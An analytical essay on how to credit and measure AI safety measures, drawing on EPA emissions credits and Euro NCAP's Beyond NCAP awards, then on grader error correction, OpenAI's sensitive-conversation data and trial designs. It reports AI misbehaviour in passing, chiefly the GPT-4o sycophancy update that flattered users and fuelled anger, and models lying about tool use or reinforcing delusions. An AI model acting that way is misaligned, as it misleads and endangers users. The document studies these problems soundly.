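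A critic can object that the fixed list allowed more credit than the evidence supported. A listed value was an average for a type of technology, and a manufacturer could claim it without showing that its own customers saved that much. The manufacturer could also use one of the other two routes to replace a listed value that was too low, but it would keep one that was too high, so errors in the list would tend to increase the total credit.

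Manufacturers can reply that testing every small improvement separately would be absurd. A company would not pay for a trial of a licence-plate lamp to earn 0.08 grams, and might keep the old lamp instead. A lamp's efficiency also varies little between cars. This argument is good for lamps but weaker for technologies whose benefit depends on the driver or the climate. The cap was a sensible compromise because it limited how much a manufacturer could gain from the least-tested claims, which in the decision rule means limiting *L* where *p* was uncertain.

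EPA has since abolished the credit scheme. It announced the decision on 12 February 2026 in a press release, *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026). EPA's final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), appeared on 18 February and repealed all of the agency's greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller gives the effective date as 20 April 2026 in *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026).

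EPA's main ground for the repeal was that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change, according to JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* (2026). The article predicted that opponents would challenge the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. The credits disappeared with the standards they counted towards, so the repeal is little evidence of whether EPA had valued particular technologies correctly.

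A separate programme sets fuel-economy standards, and it also made adjustments for off-cycle technologies. In December 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed new standards in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) and left those adjustments out when it worked out how strict the standards should be. Whether a manufacturer may use the adjustments to comply is a different question. NHTSA published the final rule on 30 September 2026, effective 30 November, as National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports. Congress had already cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero, and NHTSA expects existing fuel-economy credits to lose significant value. Developers will not put much effort into earning a credit towards a requirement that nobody enforces, however well the regulator designs the evidence rules.

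### Beyond NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers. By 2010 many new safety features were designed to prevent crashes, and manufacturers got no credit in the ratings for most of them. A good new test takes several years to develop, by which time most cars may have the feature or the law may require it. Euro NCAP therefore invited manufacturers to submit their own evidence, under a procedure called Beyond NCAP, and gave successful features an award called Euro NCAP Advanced.

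Euro NCAP's *Beyond NCAP Assessment Protocol* (2011) allowed only car manufacturers to apply and required the feature to be on sale in a model that already had at least three stars. In the first phase, the manufacturer described the feature, the safety problem and how the accidents or injuries happen. If assessors saw a potential benefit, the manufacturer moved on to the second phase and submitted its performance targets, its tests, an estimate of the casualties prevented and any experience from real roads. Euro NCAP expected the process to take around six months.

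The assessors filled in three forms in the first phase and all seven in the second:

| Form | What the assessors considered |
|---|---|
| 1. Innovation | Whether the feature is new, well described and outside the existing tests |
| 2. Safety issue | How many casualties the problem causes in Europe, and how many the feature could address |
| 3. Accident and injury mechanism | How the accidents happen, how drivers behave, and why the feature should help |
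| 4. Target requirement | Whether the manufacturer set specific and measurable targets |
| 5. Test procedure | How and where the manufacturer tested the feature, and whether independent laboratories took part |
| 6. Expected benefit | The likely effect across Europe, side effects, availability and expected sales |
| 7. Real-world experience | Whether any field data support the estimate |

The assessors scored each item from 0 to 5. Euro NCAP used the scores to find gaps in the submission and disagreements among the assessors, who then had to reach a consensus. It did not add up the scores to decide the result. In each phase, the manufacturer attended a meeting where it could explain its methods and respond to criticism.

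Euro NCAP wanted the smallest group that could do the job properly, normally five to eight experts. The experts could not work directly for a car manufacturer or parts supplier, and they could not have helped develop the feature. They signed confidentiality agreements so that manufacturers could show them commercially sensitive material. If they still had doubts about the test results, they could ask for a demonstration on the vehicle.

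A successful manufacturer got a page on Euro NCAP's website and a logo it could use in advertising only after the page was public. Euro NCAP published nothing on its website about failed applications. It planned to give other manufacturers the assessors' report and a non-confidential version of the dossier for successful applications and some failed ones. This would have let competitors, but not car buyers, learn why those applications had failed.

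Real-world evidence was the weak point. Euro NCAP asked for it only "if any exists", which was reasonable for a feature that had just gone on sale. But *Beyond NCAP* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2011), a paper by Euro NCAP staff, outside experts and employees of Ford, Honda and Hyundai, reports that manufacturers offered very little of it even for features that had been on sale outside Europe for some time. Most applicants also had to make broad assumptions about the benefit across Europe because the accident statistics were poor.

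These gaps matter because a feature can pass its tests and still work less well than expected on the road. Drivers may use it in unexpected ways, or take more risks because they feel protected. The paper acknowledges that these side effects are hard to judge from test data, and that a randomised trial before launch is often difficult to arrange. It also describes a conflict between the need for a quick answer and good real-world evaluation, which is slow. Euro NCAP chose the quick answer and could not tell which of two similar features worked better in practice.

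Manufacturers had submitted 13 systems by the time of the paper, and 11 won an award. The winners included automatic braking, lane-keeping aids and systems that call the emergency services after a crash. Manufacturers could talk to Euro NCAP informally before applying, and withdraw after the first phase, so the weakest ideas may never have reached a decision. The 85% pass rate may therefore not mean that the assessors were lenient. Van Ratingen and colleagues admit that people could easily see the scheme as biased towards industry, since it relied entirely on evidence from manufacturers. The manufacturers had also helped to design it.

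This is easier to defend because the stakes were low. An award did not change a car's star rating or excuse it from a crash test. If Euro NCAP was wrong, some buyers paid for a feature that did less than they hoped. That is a real loss, but an error would do more harm in a scheme that let manufacturers give up some other protection in return.

### What became of the awards

Euro NCAP meant the award to be temporary from the start. Once several manufacturers had shown how to test a type of feature, Euro NCAP could combine their methods into one test and add it to the ordinary rating. Van Ratingen and colleagues expected this to happen for some of the winning technologies by 2013.

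The ordinary rating now covers much of the same technology. Euro NCAP's *69th Stapp Keynote Presentation* (2025) lists emergency calling, lane departure and frontal collision avoidance among the things the organization assesses. This fits the original plan, although Euro NCAP might have added those tests anyway as the technology spread.

The scheme now gives few awards. *How safe is your car?*, Euro NCAP's online list of awards, shows only two for 2020 to 2025, to Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, both for technology that lets vehicles exchange messages with each other and with their surroundings. Euro NCAP still describes the awards in the present tense, so it seems not to have formally closed the scheme.

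Euro NCAP is also making its ordinary tests more like real driving. In January 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, reported that assessors would start checking on public roads whether cars display the correct speed limit (*Euro NCAP*, 2026). CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* describes a plan to extend road testing to other driver-assistance systems in 2029, and a move from fixed test conditions to ranges within which assessors can choose any speed or layout. As the standard test covers ordinary use better, manufacturers have less need for a separate way to claim credit.

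### What carries over to AI

Most of the paperwork would suit AI with few changes. A developer can describe its filter, explain why the standard suite misses the benefit, list the products that use the filter and hand over all the data it considered. EPA's way of avoiding double counting is also worth copying. If a filter improves both the suite score and the results in production, a reviewer who has already rewarded the better score should credit only the gain that the score doesn't reflect.

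As with Euro NCAP's three-star minimum, a developer whose model does badly on the standard suite should not be able to make up for it with claims about benefits elsewhere. EPA's cap would suit small, plausible measures such as break reminders for teenagers. A reviewer could accept fairly thin evidence for each measure, provided that the total credit stayed small and the developer could not use it to weaken another safeguard.

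Moving from special credit to a standard test would also be valuable. If several developers earned credit for measures that take effect late in a conversation, their dossiers would contain several ways of testing such measures. Evaluators could turn the best into a common test, as OpenAI has done internally with its simulated users. Developers would then compete on that test and no longer need special credit. Circulating redacted dossiers, as Euro NCAP does, would speed this up, though in AI, reviewers would have to remove details that could help people get around a safeguard.

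A fixed list of credits would not work nearly as well for AI, because a filter's effect depends on the model behind it, whereas a lamp uses about the same power on any car. If the model already refuses almost every harmful request, the filter has little left to catch. Even EPA needed different values for different vehicles, crediting a system that warms up the transmission with 1.5 grams per mile on a car and 3.2 on a light truck.

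AI developers also have less reliable measures of the outcome. EPA could measure carbon dioxide emissions, and Euro NCAP had accident statistics, though they were incomplete. An AI developer usually counts harmful responses with a grader that makes mistakes, and seldom knows how many people were harmed. A reviewer should therefore ask for the grader's error rates before accepting a precise estimate of the gain.

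AI developers can collect real-world evidence faster than car manufacturers can. Euro NCAP accepted applications without real-world data because accidents are rare and new features take years to spread through the cars on the road. A developer with millions of users can turn on a filter for a random half of them and have results on common harms within days. A reviewer therefore has little reason to accept laboratory evidence alone for a released product, unless the harm is too rare to count or withholding the safeguard from some users would be unethical.

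The greatest difference is the speed of change. A car that leaves the factory with efficient lamps will probably have similar lamps ten years later, so EPA could calculate a credit for the vehicle's whole life. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least three other models in between, so a developer could easily replace a model before a six-month assessment of it ended. Users' behavior also changes. Drivers may become careless when they trust a new feature, but people who want harmful answers look for ways past a filter and share what they find, so a safety gain may disappear within a few months even if the developer changes nothing.

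Credit for an AI safety measure should therefore apply to a particular version and expire after a fixed period. A reviewer could borrow from EPA's procedure for manufacturers' own methods and approve the measurement plan in advance, including the sample, the grader and the analysis, to avoid a full assessment every time. The developer would rerun the same comparison after each new release, and at set intervals between releases in case users had adapted. It would keep the credit only while the latest result met the threshold.

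## Measuring unwanted behaviour in real use

To show that a safety measure reduced harassment in production, a developer has to estimate how often the assistant helps with harassment, with and without the measure. The two estimates must come from the same procedure, because otherwise a change in the sample or the grader can look like a change in the model.

### From raw traffic to a rate

The developer first defines the behaviour precisely enough that two people would usually label a response the same way. Williams and colleagues, for example, count a response as "emotional reliance" if it encourages harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between user and assistant. The developer also chooses a unit to count, such as turns or users. A rate per turn gives someone who sends 100 messages a hundred times the weight of someone who sends one, so it may differ a lot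 from the share of users who encounter the behaviour.

The developer then draws a random sample of eligible traffic. Williams and colleagues gave every eligible user turn the same chance of selection and kept the conversation up to that point as context. User complaints are a poor substitute for such a sample, because someone who wanted help with fraud and got it won't report the answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, makes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. That share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

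A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its replays of past conversations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Pinterest learns more from each label by giving items a higher chance of selection if they have many views or a high risk score from a safety model. To correct for this, it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with 20 times the usual chance counts for a twentieth as much. The risk score affects which items Pinterest is likely to examine, but not whether they count as violations. Low-scoring items can still be selected, which is important if the safety measure is itself a filter, because a developer who examined only what the filter flagged would never see what it missed.

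Before grading, the developer removes names, account numbers and other identifying data. OpenAI did this automatically and published only aggregate results. But without some link between conversations, nobody can count how many people received a harmful response, or check whether a blocked user succeeded the next day. A developer could keep that link by replacing each account number with a random code.

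A grader then labels the responses. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, to judge only the last assistant turn in each conversation. For deceptive behaviour such as lying about tool use, the grader also read the private reasoning of the model being graded.

People must check a sample of these labels. At Pinterest, policy experts label a reference set, and a new measurement goes live only if the model's results are close enough to a majority vote of three human labels. Staff then keep comparing model and human labels on random subsamples. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a model was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with comparable quality.

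Finally, the developer reports the rate with the number of turns, the dates, the grader's version and error rates, and every kind of traffic it left out.

### What the exclusions hide

The traffic missing from OpenAI's GPT-5 sample may differ from the rest. Enterprise users mostly have work tasks, and their employers may have built instructions into the system. Companies that use the developer interface (API) write their own system prompts for products such as companion apps, which may lack ChatGPT features such as break reminders. Some people may use temporary chats or opt out of sharing their data because the subject is sensitive. The rate among these users could be higher or lower than in the sample.

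A developer can show how much this matters by stating what share of all traffic the sample represents. Suppose the sample represents 60% of turns, and the rate of harmful responses in that 60% falls from 50 to 30 per 100,000. If nothing changes elsewhere, the overall rate falls by 12 per 100,000, but a rise of 30 per 100,000 in the other 40% would cancel that reduction.

Exclusions can also create a false trend. If a news story about privacy leads many people with sensitive conversations to opt out, the measured rate of harmful responses may fall even though the model hasn't changed. The developer should therefore report what share was excluded in each period it compares.

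### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone. Flags therefore include some bad responses and some false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

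true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

In a sample of one million turns, of which 200 are truly bad, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would catch 160 of the bad turns and wrongly flag about 100 of the 999,800 acceptable ones. The table compares this result with two possible results for a new model.

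| Situation | Truly bad turns | Bad turns flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| New model is twice as safe | 100 | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| New model is no safer, and the grader catches only 40% of its bad turns | 200 | 80 | 100 | 180 |

If the new model produces half as many bad turns, flags per million turns fall from 260 to 180. That looks like a 31% improvement instead of 50% because the number of false alarms stays at 100. The correction gives an estimate of about 200 bad turns per million for the old model and about 100 for the new one.

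For rare behaviours, false alarms distort the rate more than missed cases do. If the grader misses the same share of violations in both measurements, both estimates fall by the same proportion and the percentage change is unaffected. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of all flags are false. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate is well over a third of the measured rate.

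Some of OpenAI's graders must have higher specificity than the one in the example. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 3.5 responses per 100,000 turns. A grader with 99.99% specificity would have produced about 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns. The published rates are not corrected for false alarms, so most of the 3.5 could still be false alarms. The researchers describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect.

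Measuring such a high specificity directly takes a great deal of human labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of scientific peer review, applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items using a much smaller set of human labels, on which the grader was right in 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. Even a perfect score on the negative cases would not have shown that the specificity was above 99%, because a grader with a specificity of 99% would get all 94 right 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader as well as about the sample.

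It is less work to have people read every flagged response. In the first two rows of the table, they would read 440 responses and find 160 bad ones for the old model and 80 for the new one. This removes the false alarms without an estimate of specificity. Missed cases are harder to find, since only about one in 25,000 of the old model's unflagged turns is bad. Weighted sampling like Pinterest's can direct readers to the turns most likely to be bad.

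Without that check, a low number of flags may be meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions. The grader detected only about a fifth of the known error patterns, and in one case it reported no defects. A result like that cannot be corrected, because a grader that misses nearly everything will report almost nothing whether or not the system is safe.

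### A grader that works better on one model

In the third row of the table, the new model is no safer than the old one, but it gets the same 180 flags as a model that is twice as safe. A grader's sensitivity could drop like this if the new model surrounds harmful advice with disclaimers or spreads it through a long, sympathetic answer. Its sensitivity to deceptive behaviour could also drop if the new model's reasoning became harder to read.

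The correction increases the error if the developer assumes that sensitivity is still 80%. It turns 180 flags into an estimate of 100 bad turns, which raises the apparent improvement from 31% to 50%, although the true improvement is zero.

A change in specificity can also hide a real gain. If the new model halves the number of bad turns but discusses suicide more openly and kindly, the grader may wrongly flag more of its good answers. If specificity falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, the grader raises 280 flags, of which 200 are false alarms, and the new model appears 8% worse than the old one.

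*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which grading by a model reversed a comparison, though it measured accuracy on biology questions rather than safety. Google's open model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large graded their answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the margin of error excluded the true result.

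The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. This value, which is also the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula avoided the confident mistake, but the margin of error ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader's labels to refine them, gave the right direction but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

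Nobody should use a grader that bad to support a safety claim. But the problem also appeared in mathematics, where the same grader was better (0.40 and 0.52). The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and weakening the claim if they differ. For a safety measure, this means collecting human labels for responses produced with and without the measure, preferably from people who don't know which responses are which.

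### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers mental health (mainly psychosis, mania and delusions), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the models' responses.

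OpenAI's standard suite had no test for mental health or emotional reliance when the previous version came out in August, so the suite could not have measured an improvement in either. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company later created tests for both and ran them on the August model. It has since added both areas to its standard testing.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in production | Fall according to clinicians | Compliant on automated test, before and after |
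|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% → 97% |

All nine results point to an improvement, but the three percentages in each row measure different things. The production figures and the automated tests compare the October model with an earlier version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced, and they judged conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

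The choice of comparator could account for much of the difference. If the production and clinician figures for mental health applied to the same conversations and labels, the new model would have 35% of the August model's failures and 61% of GPT-4o's, so the August model would have failed 74% more often than GPT-4o. In that case, part of the 65% improvement would come from fixing a problem that GPT-5 had introduced.

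There is limited outside evidence for such a setback. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, reports that digital campaigners gave both models the same 120 prompts and got 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. Chance could explain a gap of that size, and clinicians may apply different standards from an automated grader. OpenAI could resolve the question by having clinicians rate all three models on the same conversations. It would also need to specify which version of GPT-4o it meant, because an April 2025 update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots.

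The automated tests probably exaggerate the gain in two of the areas. On mental health, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with 65% in production. OpenAI had built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. On self-harm, the drop was 61%, close to the production figure. The improvement there would have been visible without the new tests, since failures on the two self-harm tests already in OpenAI's suite fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%.

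Outsiders may have little data except the scores on these deliberately hard tests. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses OpenAI's scores, with what it calls simplifying assumptions, to estimate that 8% of ChatGPT's responses in relevant real conversations were undesirable in late 2025. The true share could be far lower.

Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two people who each chose "undesirable" at random half the time would agree in 50%, so the clinicians shared a standard but often disagreed about how to apply it. This disagreement limits how well anyone can validate an automated grader, because there is no settled answer to compare its grades with. OpenAI does not state whether the clinicians knew which model had written a response, knowledge that could have influenced their ratings, especially when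 judgments differ this much.

The production figures are the most relevant to users and the hardest to check. OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor the number of conversations behind the figures, so readers cannot calculate how many poor replies were prevented or the margin of error. It estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A 65% reduction in poor replies to these messages would prevent about 3.3 poor replies per 100,000 messages if 10% of the replies were originally poor, but about 0.7 if 2% were.

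Finding the conversations to grade is also difficult. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that its detection system misses fewer people in distress, but the system may still miss people who express their distress indirectly. The model may respond worst to those people, so the production figure could overstate how well the update worked. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to the new model and "additional safeguards" together, and separating their effects requires a controlled comparison.

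The update raised the share of invented answers on a test of short factual questions from 49% to 52%. OpenAI does not report whether the model became too cautious with people who were not in distress.

None of these data show whether users' health improved. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched an American medical centre's records for harm and found chatbot interactions that worsened psychosis in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. Many of the cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o, but the study's design cannot establish the cause. The study treats its figure as consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the comparison means little because the study's figure is a share of diagnosed patients, not of all users. The researchers call for studies that follow patients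 over time and include their chat logs, which would be a much better way to look for an effect on health.

### Later models and outside tests

Williams and colleagues found that responses encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unwanted responses in the mental-health category rose from 3.5 to 5.2, though the 3.5 represents only about seven responses. The data cover the Thinking versions of the models, whereas the October 2025 update was to the default version, so they don't show whether the gains from that update lasted. They do support making credit for a safety gain depend on repeated measurement.

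Outside researchers' tests of OpenAI's models have had mixed results. *Between Help and Harm* found gpt-5-nano considerably safer than gpt-4o-mini in mental-health crises, but both are small models that ChatGPT doesn't use by default. After the October update, psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK still got dangerous advice from the free version of ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). That is compatible with a 65% improvement, which would leave 35% of the failures.

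*Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares OpenAI's models with Ash, a mental-health app. On prompts about self-harm and suicide, it found harmful responses in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.4% for Ash. Williams and colleagues found no comparable rise for GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's production data, where they report 5.6, 5.5 and 5.0 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 turns for the same three generations. The two studies used different prompts and definitions, and may have used different variants of the models.

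Outside testers may not know which version of a model they are testing. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested GPT-5.5 Instant through ChatGPT and could record only the name on the screen, because the consumer interface did not identify the underlying version. None of these studies had access to a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, so none can confirm or refute OpenAI's production figures.

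### Risk that emerges over several conversations

In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT for cases where a user's earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new training and "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. The model can consult these notes in a later conversation, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

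On difficult internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting scores. If "50%" is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% safe responses, which would remove three quarters of the unsafe ones, or from 20% to 30%, which would remove an eighth.

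OpenAI also evaluated the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make the model treat an innocent question as a threat. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries, which is some evidence against a large side effect.

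OpenAI gives no production rate for this update. The usual procedure would not produce a suitable one, because a grader that sees only one conversation cannot detect a danger that depends on another conversation from the week before. The developer would need to sample users instead of turns, link each user's conversations through a random code, and show the grader the relevant history along with the response. That history would have to be the original conversations rather than the safety summaries, because the grader would otherwise miss any warning signs the summaries left out.

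## Showing that the safety measure caused the change

Suppose the developer of the harassment filter finds 60 harmful responses per 100,000 turns in the month before launch and 45 in the month after, using the same sampling procedure and an equally accurate grader both times. The rate has fallen by a quarter, as the developer claimed, but the filter may not be the reason.

### What else changes around a launch

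Users change what they ask for as they find new uses for the product, and Williams and colleagues also mention world events, new third-party tools, seasonal habits, and privacy updates that affect whose data the developer can sample. The developer also rewrites system prompts, bans accounts and adjusts other safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sample runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025 and its GPT-5.2 sample from 11 December to 31 January, so comparing the two models also means comparing late autumn with a period that includes the Christmas holidays.

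To see how much rates move without a change of model, Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates during each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. They left out weeks with little data and all of GPT-5.4, whose data covered too little of its time in use. As mentioned earlier, the median category varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was greater, so the largest changes came with a change of model.

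The researchers warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during the deployments confound this analysis. It therefore cannot show how much of the variation came from users. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 35 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, and three or eight cases in a week would not be unusual.

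A 25% fall after launch is weak evidence that the filter caused it if the rate has often moved that much without a launch. The developer needs to estimate what the rate would have been in the same weeks without the filter. The best of several ways to do this is to choose at random who gets the filter.

### Random assignment

In a randomised trial, the developer randomly assigns each eligible user to the filter or the existing system, runs both over the same weeks and compares the results. News stories, holidays, new system prompts and influences nobody has thought of then affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups comes from the filter or from chance.

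A randomised comparison assumes that one user's assignment doesn't affect another user's results. The assumption fails if blocked users open second accounts and are assigned to the unfiltered group, because their requests raise that group's rate and make the filter look better than it is. The developer should also randomise by user instead of by conversation, because otherwise a blocked user can start a new conversation and may get the old system.

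Users who leave can also bias the comparison. If the filter drives harassers away from the product, its group will have fewer of them than the other group, and the rate of harmful responses per turn will mix the effect of their departure with the filter's effect on responses. The developer can avoid this by counting harmful responses per user originally assigned to each group, including users who left.

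A trial leaves some users without the safeguard. This is usually acceptable when the developer doesn't know whether the safeguard works or what its side effects are, since those users are no worse off than before the trial. It is unacceptable when good evidence already shows that the safeguard prevents severe harm, as it might for a feature that directs suicidal users to emergency help. The developer could still randomise between two versions of such a feature. It could also learn something about a filter through shadow deployment, running the filter on real traffic and only recording what it would have blocked, but this leaves the users in those conversations unprotected.

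### Staggered release

A developer who intends to protect everyone can randomise the order in which people get the safeguard. It might divide its users into four groups and turn on a harassment filter for one more group each week. If harassment falls equally in all four groups in the second week, when only two have the filter, something other than the filter caused the drop.

The design assumes that the order of release is unrelated to how the rates would have changed without the filter. Engineers often break this assumption for sensible reasons. They may start with a small market, where a fault would do little damage, or with the market that has the worst problem. An analysis that assumes a constant effect can also give the wrong answer if the filter's effect changes over time. For example, if users need three weeks to find a way around the filter, results in the groups that got it early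 will already be getting worse when the last group starts.

Releasing the measure by country rather than by account makes it harder for users to cross between groups. However, with only a few countries, a single election or school holiday can distort the result.

A staggered release is easier to justify than a long trial because everyone eventually gets the safeguard. But if attackers are already exploiting a dangerous weakness, even a delay of a few weeks is too long, and the developer should release the fix everywhere at once and accept weaker evidence of its effect.

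### Comparison with an untreated group

Sometimes the developer did not assign the groups at all. Users of an older version of the app may lack the filter, or the developer may not yet have adapted it to some languages. The developer can then compare the change among users who have the filter with the change among those who don't. In this invented example, the rates are harmful responses per 100,000 turns:

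| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 30 | 15 | −50% |
| Without the filter | 30 | 24 | −20% |

The rate fell by 20% among people who never had the filter, so something else was reducing harassment. If it reduced harassment equally in the filtered group, that group would have gone from 30 to 24 with no filter. It went to 15, which is 37.5% below 24:

1 − (15/30) / (24/30) = 0.375.

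The developer can attribute a reduction of 37.5% to the filter, not 50%. This calculation assumes that without the filter, both groups' rates would have changed by the same proportion, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. The developer can't test this directly, but can check whether the rates changed by the same proportion in earlier months. If the same calculation finds a 20% "effect" between two months before the filter existed, the groups are a poor match.

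When the groups start at different levels, the answer also depends on whether the developer compares proportional or absolute changes. Suppose the rate in the unfiltered group fell from 60 to 48 per 100,000. That is still a fall of 20%, so the proportional calculation again gives 37.5%. But it is also a fall of 12 per 100,000. If the filtered group would also have fallen by 12 without the filter, it would have reached 18, and the reduction attributable to the filter, from 18 to 15, is only 17%. The developer should choose which comparison to use before it sees the results and explain why that choice suits the behaviour.

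The comparison is especially misleading if the developer put the filter where the previous month's rate was highest. A more normal month tends to follow an unusually bad one, so the rate there would probably have fallen without the filter.

Whether the comparison is ethical depends on why the second group has no filter. If the group cannot have one yet, the comparison leaves its members no worse off. If the developer could give them the filter and withholds it only to keep a comparison group, the developer needs the same justification as for a randomised trial.

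### Interrupted time series

If everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, the developer can compare the results only with the product's own history. The developer can take many measurements before and after that day, project the earlier trend forward, and see how far the later rates differ from the projection.

For example, weekly rates might run 40, 38, 36 and 34 before launch and 26, 24, 22 and 20 after it. The average falls from 37 to 23, or 38%. But the rate was already falling by two a week. If that trend had continued, the later rates would have been 32, 30, 28 and 26, averaging 29, so the reduction relative to the trend is 21%. Real data are much less tidy, and four weeks would be far too few to tell a trend from noise or to detect a seasonal pattern.

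An interrupted time series is valid only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else affecting the rate changed at about the same time. The second condition often fails in AI, because developers tend to release a safeguard together with a new model or system prompt. The developer can launch the safeguard on a separate date and track a behaviour that it should not affect. For example, if invented facts fall as sharply as harassment on the day a harassment filter starts, the cause is probably a change in the sample or another change to the system.

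This is the weakest of these designs, but it does not withhold the safeguard from anyone. It may therefore be the only option for a measure that protects people from immediate and serious harm.

### A favourable trial of a harmful update

A randomised trial measures effects only on the outcomes the developer chose to record, and the developer can choose the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

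Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared them with users of the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the new version because the signals from users were positive. By Sunday 27 April it had enough evidence to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

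The trial may have been good evidence that users preferred the new model, but not that the model was safe, because people often like agreeable answers, including harmful ones. The update also added users' ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A trial that relied on the same kind of rating was therefore unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

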